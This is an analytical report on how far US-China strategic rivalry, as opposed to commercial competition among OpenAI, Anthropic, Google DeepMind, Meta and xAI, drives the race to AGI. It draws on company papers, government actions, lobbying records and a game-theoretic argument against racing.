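# How far military and strategic competition drives the US corporate race to AGI

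## The companies, the government and what it means to drive a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Five American companies lead the attempt to build it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The US government describes this work as a contest with China. The White House, on its page presenting *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

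Strategic competition, meaning rivalry between states for lasting military, economic and political advantage, is one possible cause of the companies' race to AGI. The companies also compete for customers and capital, and some of their founders believe that they in particular ought to reach AGI first. The existence of this rivalry between states therefore doesn't show that it causes the companies to race. Estimating how much it contributes requires first establishing who the parties are and what would count as an answer.

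### The companies and their owners

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes Muse. Elon Musk's xAI, part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, makes Grok.

Google and Meta can fund much of their AI work from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such business and have relied on outside capital, much of it from the companies that sell them compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models). In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. By November a further funding round reportedly valued the company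 at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company that morning and Google owned 13.4%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Both also sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Commitments of that size give a company a reason to move quickly that is unrelated to competition with China.

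Investors have less say than their stakes suggest. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, Lichtenberg notes, and the company's seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial arm and held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Investors therefore mostly cannot dismiss the people who set the direction, and a founder's beliefs may count for more at these companies than at an ordinary listed company.

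### The parts of the government

"The government" is shorthand for several bodies that want different things. At the White House, Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The name follows from a September 2026 executive order in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Researchers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, but in a recent US government document the phrase may mean a chatbot.

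The task force has to reconcile officials who disagree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, working behind the scenes for some oversight of the labs. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon were wary of anything that might slow model development or reduce competition. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Wiles has since left the post from which she coordinated AI policy. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, told Curi that the officials all agree with the president that "we need to win".

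The Commerce Department handles much of the routine contact. It administers export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips abroad, and manages voluntary reviews of new models. Curi reports that it has already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In June 2026 Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats this as a sharp change of course. Commerce also houses a technical centre for AI standards, CAISSI. The centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

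Different parts of the US government have different roles in AI, so a claim that Washington speeds up the race or slows it down has to specify which office does so. The Pentagon, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, buys AI for military use. The intelligence agencies also buy AI, and they monitor foreign labs. Congress can write binding law and controls the budget, but Kupor argues that fixed legislation would go out of date almost at once. For now, the administration relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

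### What the prize is

The race to AGI has no agreed endpoint. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor used their own definition of AGI. The editors found that most of the definitions described a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of work, with some autonomy. The contributors had no common definition of "race" either, and several described a competition to reach some AGI-enabled weapon that they left undefined. The companies add to the confusion by using "powerful AI" or "transformative AI" to mean roughly the same thing as AGI.

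"Advantage" is just as ambiguous, and here the ambiguity seriously weakens the argument. In the narrow sense it means military advantage, such as better weapons, faster targeting, stronger cyber operations and sharper intelligence. In the broad sense it includes economic weight, control of technical standards and political influence abroad. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, separate the two by distinguishing five races between the United States and China. Three are to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries build on. The fourth, the sprint to AGI, contributes to all three. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which neither country should want to win. They argue that the United States may hold a narrow lead in the sprint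 and still lose the other races, citing slow procurement at the Pentagon and China's lead in industrial robots.

The broad sense makes it very hard to tell strategic motives from commercial ones. Kahl and Mitre quote Sacks as saying, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." By that standard, an American company serves the national interest every time it signs a foreign customer, so its sales don't show whether its managers care about China. Evidence about the narrow sense distinguishes the motives better, because a lab can serve civilian customers while refusing military ones.

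What a lab builds is, on its own, little evidence of its motive, because AI is dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI's civilian and military applications are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. For example, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, so a lab may build a military capability without wanting one.

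At the extreme, the narrow and broad senses merge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower or dictate terms to all rivals. It contrasts this with the "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over a great deal of human work without giving anyone such an advantage. Someone who holds the dominance doctrine has reason to treat a few months' lead as a matter of national survival, while someone who holds the replacement doctrine has reason to treat it as a matter of market share.

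### Four roles for strategic competition

In this report, a factor drives the race if removing it would change whether, how fast or in what direction the companies build AGI. Strategic competition could be a motive, a source of speed, an enabler or merely a justification, and people who argue about the race often switch between these meanings without noticing.

Strategic competition is a motive if people at the companies build AGI because they want the United States, or democracies generally, to have it before China does. The best evidence would be a choice that loses the company money and that nothing else explains. For example, a lab's board might refuse a legal $5 billion sale of its best model to a Chinese conglomerate, with minutes that record worry about the Chinese military and none about reputation or theft. Evidence against the motive would include a lab that sold freely to such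 buyers until a law stopped it, or a research plan that predates the rivalry and has hardly changed since. A sincere motive can still fail the removal test, because an executive who fears China may also want the money, and might build the same thing at the same pace for the money alone.

Strategic competition is a source of speed if the companies would build AGI without it, only more slowly. The evidence for this would be in their schedules. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a strong model in March, and an American lab moves its next training run from September to May and halves its safety testing to do so. If the American lab does the same whenever any competitor releases anything, it is responding to ordinary product competition from a company that happens to be Chinese. A reaction to Chinese progress that threatens no sales, such as a military system, would settle the question if the lab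 did not react the same way to equally good work from a rival in California. If schedules changed after American releases but not after Chinese ones, that would be evidence against strategic competition as a source of speed.

An enabler reduces the obstacles companies face without necessarily changing what they want. If a data centre faces a four-year wait for permits and a grid connection, but officials waive the reviews because of China and the site opens in two years, competition has sped up the race by two years at that site, even if nobody at the company cares about China. Confirming this role requires evidence that a rule changed, that officials changed it because of the competition, and that the old rule was holding the company up. The case fails if the company was short of chips and would have waited anyway, or if officials were granting the same waivers to warehouses.

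The last role is justification, in which people cite the competition but it changes nothing. A chief executive might present a new data centre as America's answer to Beijing when the company had signed the contracts a year earlier based on customer forecasts. It would fit this role if executives stressed China to Senate committees but didn't mention it on investor calls, while budgets and release dates stayed the same. A single decision shown to have depended on the competition would count against it. Justification is easily confused with enabling. If an executive who does not care about China uses it to talk senators out of a safety rule that would have slowed the company, the argument is a pretext, but it still enables the company to move faster.

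More than one role can apply at once, and the mix may differ between companies and between years. "Removal" could mean imagining a China whose labs lag five years behind, or one whose labs are just as good but whose government is friendly with Washington. Only the second removes the strategic rivalry while keeping the commercial competitor. Beliefs matter as much as facts. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its actual state. Similarly, a belief that China is racing towards AGI can drive American companies even if China is not.

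### Why behaviour counts for more than words

The participants' own statements about their motives are weak evidence, because they are easy to make and tailored to their audience. Stanciuc describes a document, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed alongside Trump. An executive might have signed it out of fear of China, to get permits, or to avoid annoying the president. People are also poor judges of their own reasons, particularly when they have a patriotic motive as well as several billion dollars at stake.

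Money is better evidence because someone has to part with it. It shows who could stop the work by withdrawing it, but not why they pay. A small customer with legal powers can also have more leverage than its spending suggests. Policy changes are public and dated, so one can compare what companies did before and after them. They are more direct evidence of what officials wanted than of what companies wanted, and are most useful for testing the enabler role.

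The most informative evidence is how companies behave under conflicting pressures. When profit and national advantage both favour the same step, taking it is consistent with every theory of what drives the race. The pressures conflict when a Chinese customer offers good money, when the military wants something that a lab has forbidden, or when a lab would like to slow down but fears that others will not. Such cases are few, and each has its own complications (a refusal may protect a brand as well as a principle), but a handful of them is probably better evidence than a large number of speeches.

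### Two races that the state paid for

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a poor guide to what drives the AGI companies, though it is the usual comparison. The US Army ran it, the government paid about $2 billion for it, and the product had no private customers. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Without the war, there would have been no bomb in 1945. Yet even there, the work continued after the original motive of many of the scientists had gone. They had joined for fear of a German bomb, but nearly everyone except the physicist Joseph Rotblat stayed when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one.

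Early computing is a closer parallel to the present case. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. In the 1950s IBM built the computers for the Air Force's air-defence network, and in the early 1960s the military and the space programme bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms produced. Businesses later became the main customers. The frontier labs have gone in the opposite direction. They began with private capital, sold to consumers and companies, and then added the Pentagon as one more customer. If strategic competition drives these labs, it must do so mainly through what private people believe or what officials permit, buy and forbid, because the government does not own the project as it did with the atomic bomb.

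On one view, the labs race because they fear what China would do with AGI if it built it first. On another, they compete with each other for customers and capital, and bring up China when somebody proposes to slow them down. On a third, the founders' own fears and ambitions started the race, and still drive it because none of the founders trusts the others to build AGI.

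## The view that fear of China drives the companies

Hardly anyone thinks that fear of China is all that moves the frontier labs. The serious version of the view is that AGI will decide which countries can defend themselves, that China is the only other country likely to build it soon, and that some of the people who run the American labs believe this and act on it. The reasoning has five steps:

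1. AGI, or the superintelligence that follows it, will give whoever controls it a large military and economic advantage.
2. A lead may compound, because AI speeds up AI research.
3. China is close enough behind to catch up.
4. An authoritarian government with such a lead would be dangerous to its own people and to everyone else.
5. Democracies, and the companies in them, must therefore stay ahead.

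### The argument in its holders' words

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its first influential statement in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter in war. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, using better sensors to find submarines and tiny drones to sabotage launchers.

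Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more careful argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of AI systems working at the level of the best human experts. He allows that it might hold, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it. Both men say little about how long it takes to turn an invention into a weapon. The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War already had its guided bombs, whereas a weapon designed by an AI system would still have to be tested and manufactured. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply quickly, but this assumes a second breakthrough in addition to the AI itself.

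The claim that a lead in AI compounds explains the hurry. In most industries, a company that is six months behind can hope to catch up. Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one, so that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superior ones. Whoever is behind when that process starts may then never catch up, a danger Amodei calls a "runaway advantage". If bottlenecks such as scarce chips or experiments that take weeks slow AI research instead, a lead of a few months would not grow, and most of the urgency would disappear.

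Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that China's models were at best comparable with those of second-tier American labs, but he thought China could still catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's equivalent in performance per dollar, and China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the entire United States has. He was guessing about China's intent, though, since his forecast of an all-out effort begins "If and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

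Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear that an authoritarian lead would end a dictator's dependence on other people. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who would obey them. Aschenbrenner argues that a ruler with robotic forces and automated surveillance would no longer need to fear a coup or a revolt, and could stay in power permanently. He trusts democracy because he does not know which values are right, and a government that nobody can remove leaves no way to correct its mistakes. Amodei ranks the CCP first among those who might misuse powerful AI, since it combines strong AI labs, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. He ranks democracies second and AI companies fourth, so he seems to consider an American lead safer than a Chinese one, but not safe.

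Amodei had proposed how democracies should respond in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calling his plan the "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes this would bring an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment after the Cold War when liberal democracy seemed to have won.

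Scaling up quickly is part of the strategy, so an American lab that builds faster helps carry it out. Aschenbrenner says more bluntly that the companies "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military". He too would offer China a deal, including a promise not to interfere in its affairs, but only once it was clear that the United States would win.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

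The argument reached an official document in November 2024, in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) contains the commission's leading AI proposal, which calls on Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defines AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

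The proposal resembled the Manhattan Project less than its name suggests, because private companies would still have built the AGI. The commission wanted Congress to allow broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would have made the government a guaranteed customer. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items needed for AI development a "DX rating", the top priority in the defence ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before all others. If Congress had adopted the proposal, strategic competition would have become a powerful enabler of the companies' work on AGI.

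The commission's evidence for the urgency was thin. It judged that the United States led in AI models, total compute and, with its allies, advanced chips. Its key findings on China list military uses of AI, such as unmanned vehicles and "cognitive warfare", but no Chinese AGI programme. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US military and stood to gain from more defence spending on AI. He argued at the time that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. That may well be true, but it is an argument for leading in any important technology.

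The recommendation still suited the mood in Washington, where Axios (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI. In its next report, the commission asked for an initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology as well as AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The AI chapter of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) concerns China's attempt to control the whole supply chain, from silicon wafers to finished models. The proposals described in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are practical and include security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for sensitive uses. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the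 United States needs.

### Two versions of 2028

The fullest statement from a company is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and extending their lead. An American lab makes a leap in 2028 that China doesn't match until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap, good-enough AI across much of the Global South.

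Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, the spread of a country's AI technology abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability while AI transforms the economy. It considers intelligence the most important, but thinks China could make up for slightly weaker models by using them faster and more widely. The company objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won for good. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects a point after which the loser cannot recover. Without such a point, a single month should matter less, and cutting corners to save one is harder to justify.

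In the paper, Anthropic assesses China's position mainly by its computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet it says the best American models are "at least several months ahead", a small gap that it attributes to talented Chinese researchers and two loopholes. Chinese labs smuggle in restricted American chips or rent them in foreign data centres. They also carry out "distillation attacks", in which they use thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them. Anthropic therefore asks the US government to tighten and enforce the chip controls, punish distillation, and promote exports of American AI.

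All three requests would also be good for Anthropic's business. Distillation lets competitors benefit from its research at a fraction of the cost, weaker Chinese labs would mean fewer cheap alternatives to Claude, and Claude is one of the products Washington would promote. The company may be sincere, but the paper alone is not enough to establish that.

The other companies make similar arguments in support of their own preferred policies. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees with Amodei that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. The paper adds that OpenAI has cited competition with China to argue against restrictions on training with copyrighted material. Those restrictions would cost the company money even if China had no AI labs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague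 James Manyika made a milder argument in February 2025, writing that democracies should lead in AI development.

Meta drew a different conclusion from the rivalry with China. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closing American models would not stop China from getting them, since its spies could steal them, and that the United States would do better to release them openly. Open release was Meta's product strategy at the time. Musk founded xAI with the declared purpose of understanding the universe, which is unrelated to China. Palantir, which builds on other companies' frontier models, makes the most openly military case. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that Silicon Valley has a duty to use its engineering talent for national defence.

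### What a frightened company would do

A company driven by fear of China should sometimes support policies that cost it sales. Export controls on chips are a much better test of this for chip sellers than for labs. Amodei opposes all sales of chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to China, and compares them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Anthropic does not sell chips, so the policy costs it nothing directly. Nvidia does, and Phenomenal World (2025) recounts that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, personally lobbied Trump to lift a ban on selling its H20 chips to China, arguing that America is better off if China depends on American designs. Both men appealed to the national interest while recommending policies that suited their own companies.

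A better test came in September 2025, when Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, including those based outside China. It later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. No law required this, and it comes close to showing a real strategic motive. It isn't conclusive, because those customers were well placed to distill Claude, and a company might have cut them off just to protect its product. But a lab that cared only about revenue would have had to value that protection very highly.

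The view also predicts behavior that a company would be less likely to show for other reasons. A lab that feared Chinese spies as much as Aschenbrenner does would pay for very tight security even when it slowed its researchers. A lab that worried only about an autocracy getting AGI first would be nearly as content to see an American competitor win as to win itself, and might pool its chips or research with that competitor. A lab that believed the US had a comfortable lead should be willing to use some of it to slow down, as Amodei proposed in 2026.

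How soon the labs expect AGI also matters. ICLE, an American law and economics institute, notes that the case for strict chip controls depends on transformative AI arriving within about two to three years. China cannot easily replace the chips it is denied in that time, but it probably could over fifteen years, and the controls would have given it a reason to try. A company that talks about AGI in two years when it lobbies for export controls, but plans its own spending around a much later date, would be showing that it does not believe the timeline it gives policymakers.

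### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the advice to race, not the sincerity of those who give it. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon, that it could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters greatly who gets it, and that others are racing. They still conclude that racing is against a country's own interest, even if that country is likely to win.

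Their main reason is that a race raises several separate risks of catastrophe, and making AI do what its developers intend would remove only one of them. Perfectly obedient AGI could still help a small group seize power, lead a country that is losing the race to start a preventive war, or take over so many decisions that people could not regain control. The remedies for these risks are largely laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to develop, and faster AI research does little to speed them up.

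Racing also undermines technical safety work. A test that reveals a dangerous model does little good if competition keeps the lab from stopping. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

They also doubt that a country could gain a decisive advantage, which may require being many steps ahead rather than one. A rival can shrink the gap by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. They set out the outcomes for two countries as a game to show how these points change the decision. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

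| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In the bottom row, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Their conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a country with those payoffs still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back (3 either way) and gains by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back therefore has reason to race.

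The argument therefore rests on their further claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. Suppose China would race with probability *r* if the United States raced, and *q* if it held back. On the bottom row's numbers, racing is worth 3 − 2*r* to the United States on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is less than two-thirds of *r*. If China were 90% likely to race when the United States did, holding back would be better only if it reduced that probability to below 60%.

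Two things could make restraint more attractive than this. Cooperation might bring further benefits, such as shared safety research, that would make it more valuable for both sides to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also allow that an AI catastrophe might be worse than domination by a rival. In that case, racing could be a mistake even against an opponent certain to race, though they take no position on this case. The physicist Max Tegmark is less hesitant and calls the entente strategy contrary to American security interests, because nobody knows how to control the AGI that the winner would build.

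Aschenbrenner gives the best reply. He accepts that a close race would be extremely dangerous but doubts that a treaty could prevent one. He argues that Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by cheating. If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, a country could gain that lead by secretly breaking an agreement, so no one would trust the agreement to hold. He concludes that safety has to come from a large lead, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, can spend six months making its systems safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that countries would need ways to verify an agreement and punish violations, but they concede that without international coordination, racing may be one of the few options left.

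Anthropic makes a similar case for an American lead. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent safety work, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It mainly proposes holding China back, which would not require American companies to hurry. This partly answers the objection, but the Chinese government may well see an effort to deny it chips as the start of the race and respond accordingly.

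Competition among the American companies is the harder problem. The country's lead over China doesn't let any single company slow down without risking its position against the others. If OpenAI stopped for six months to make its next model safe, Chinese labs might still be behind at the end, but Anthropic and Google might not be. For a two-year lead over China to give the American companies any time for safety, they would have to slow down together, or someone would have to make them.

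## The view that commercial rivalry drives them and China is the justification

Some critics of the industry think this competition among American companies is the only race to AGI under way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls the race with China a "dangerous fiction". In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage in Amadori and colleagues, the existing race is between mostly American companies and "is being run against each other". On this view, the labs hurry because the best model attracts customers, capital and researchers, and they bring up China when they want something from Washington.

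The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about the American companies even if Beijing is trying to build AGI, since a company can cite a real threat without being motivated by it.

### Why the companies would race anyway

A lab has to hurry because its customers can leave. A business that has built its software on Anthropic's Claude can usually switch to a model from OpenAI or Google with modest changes to its code, so the lab with the second-best model must catch up or cut its prices. Anthropic is also under pressure from its spending commitments to Google and Amazon, which it can meet only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep believing that it will. The labs also compete for the few people who know how to train frontier models. In June 2025 Meta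 paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's work on superintelligence.

Success in one of these contests helps in the others. The best model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for compute. That compute attracts researchers and trains the next model. Slowing down would endanger a lab's position in all of these contests, even if China had no AI industry.

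Some of the labs' best-known changes of plan fit this account. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved staff onto competing products. Three years later, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. Chinese releases can have a similar effect. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman promised to bring some releases forward and wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He was writing in public, partly for customers, but the remark suggests he saw DeepSeek more as a commercial rival than as a threat to national survival.

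Most Chinese labs also have far less money than their US rivals. Zhipu AI, one of the better known, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI therefore has more reason to worry about losing customers to Google next year than to Zhipu.

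The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. This position is milder than Ó hÉigeartaigh's because the rivalry between the states could be real even if the companies race mainly for their own reasons.

### What companies asked for in China's name

The evidence that China serves as a justification comes mostly from lobbying. In *US-China AI Race* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, describes industry and national security figures citing the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win state support for large-scale AI. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gives a fuller account. It draws on a forthcoming paper that its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh are not independent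 sources. The reporter discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

American worry about losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money to help OpenAI keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one official's impression, but an intelligence official was better placed than most people to know whether such a project existed. Altman may have read too much into the State Council's plan, which covered AI in general and was not a crash programme for AGI. OpenAI did not get the billions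 from the government and raised them from Microsoft instead.

Zuckerberg used the argument to resist restrictions. In April 2018 he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies and argued that limiting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government, which suggests that his concern was either recent or raised because it was convenient. Congress passed no general privacy law in the following years.

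Opponents of antitrust law also cited competition with China. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* quotes Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, as saying in May 2019 that China would not break up its own companies. In September 2021, twelve former security officials published a letter warning that American antitrust bills would make China more competitive. The signatories' ties to large technology companies became public a week later.

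The AI Now Institute later listed the arms race among the key arguments used against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. None had become law by 2025. But most bills fail, and these had plenty of opponents with no interest in China, so their failure doesn't show that the argument worked.

By 2023 many senators were already persuaded. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a common assumption in those hearings. This is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Altman linked American values to lightly regulated AI by talking about small businesses. The study calls this contradictory, because the most powerful technology companies buy AI startups, or hire away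 their founders and staff when they can't buy them.

The argument reached state politics in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were, a reason unrelated to China. The companies also disagreed about the bill, though they all faced the same competition from China. OpenAI opposed it and Musk supported it, while Anthropic, having won amendments, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

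In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement for Scale AI in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale had signed a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022 and stood to gain from any increase in military spending on AI. It is hard to trace a particular decision to the advertisement, and Scale's connections mattered more. Trump had already picked Michael Kratsios, a former Scale managing director, to run the White House science office.

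OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House is the clearest example of a company using China to justify all its requests. Officials were collecting comments for what became the AI Action Plan, and by Transformer's count OpenAI named China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government and freedom to train on copyrighted material. The plan Trump published in July included measures on the first two but nothing on copyright. Google and Anthropic also appealed to international competition in their submissions, though Google referred more vaguely to a "global AI competition". The administration already wanted to build quickly, so OpenAI may have obtained only what officials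 intended to do anyway.

According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI threatened to relocate its business if the US government did not give it enough support. A company whose main aim was for America to have AGI first would be unlikely to propose leaving. OpenAI may have been bluffing, but that would be a reason to doubt its warnings about China too.

### The super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, began in August 2025 as a $100 million network. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections, provided they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group pledged to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with policies that "stifle innovation". The group supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

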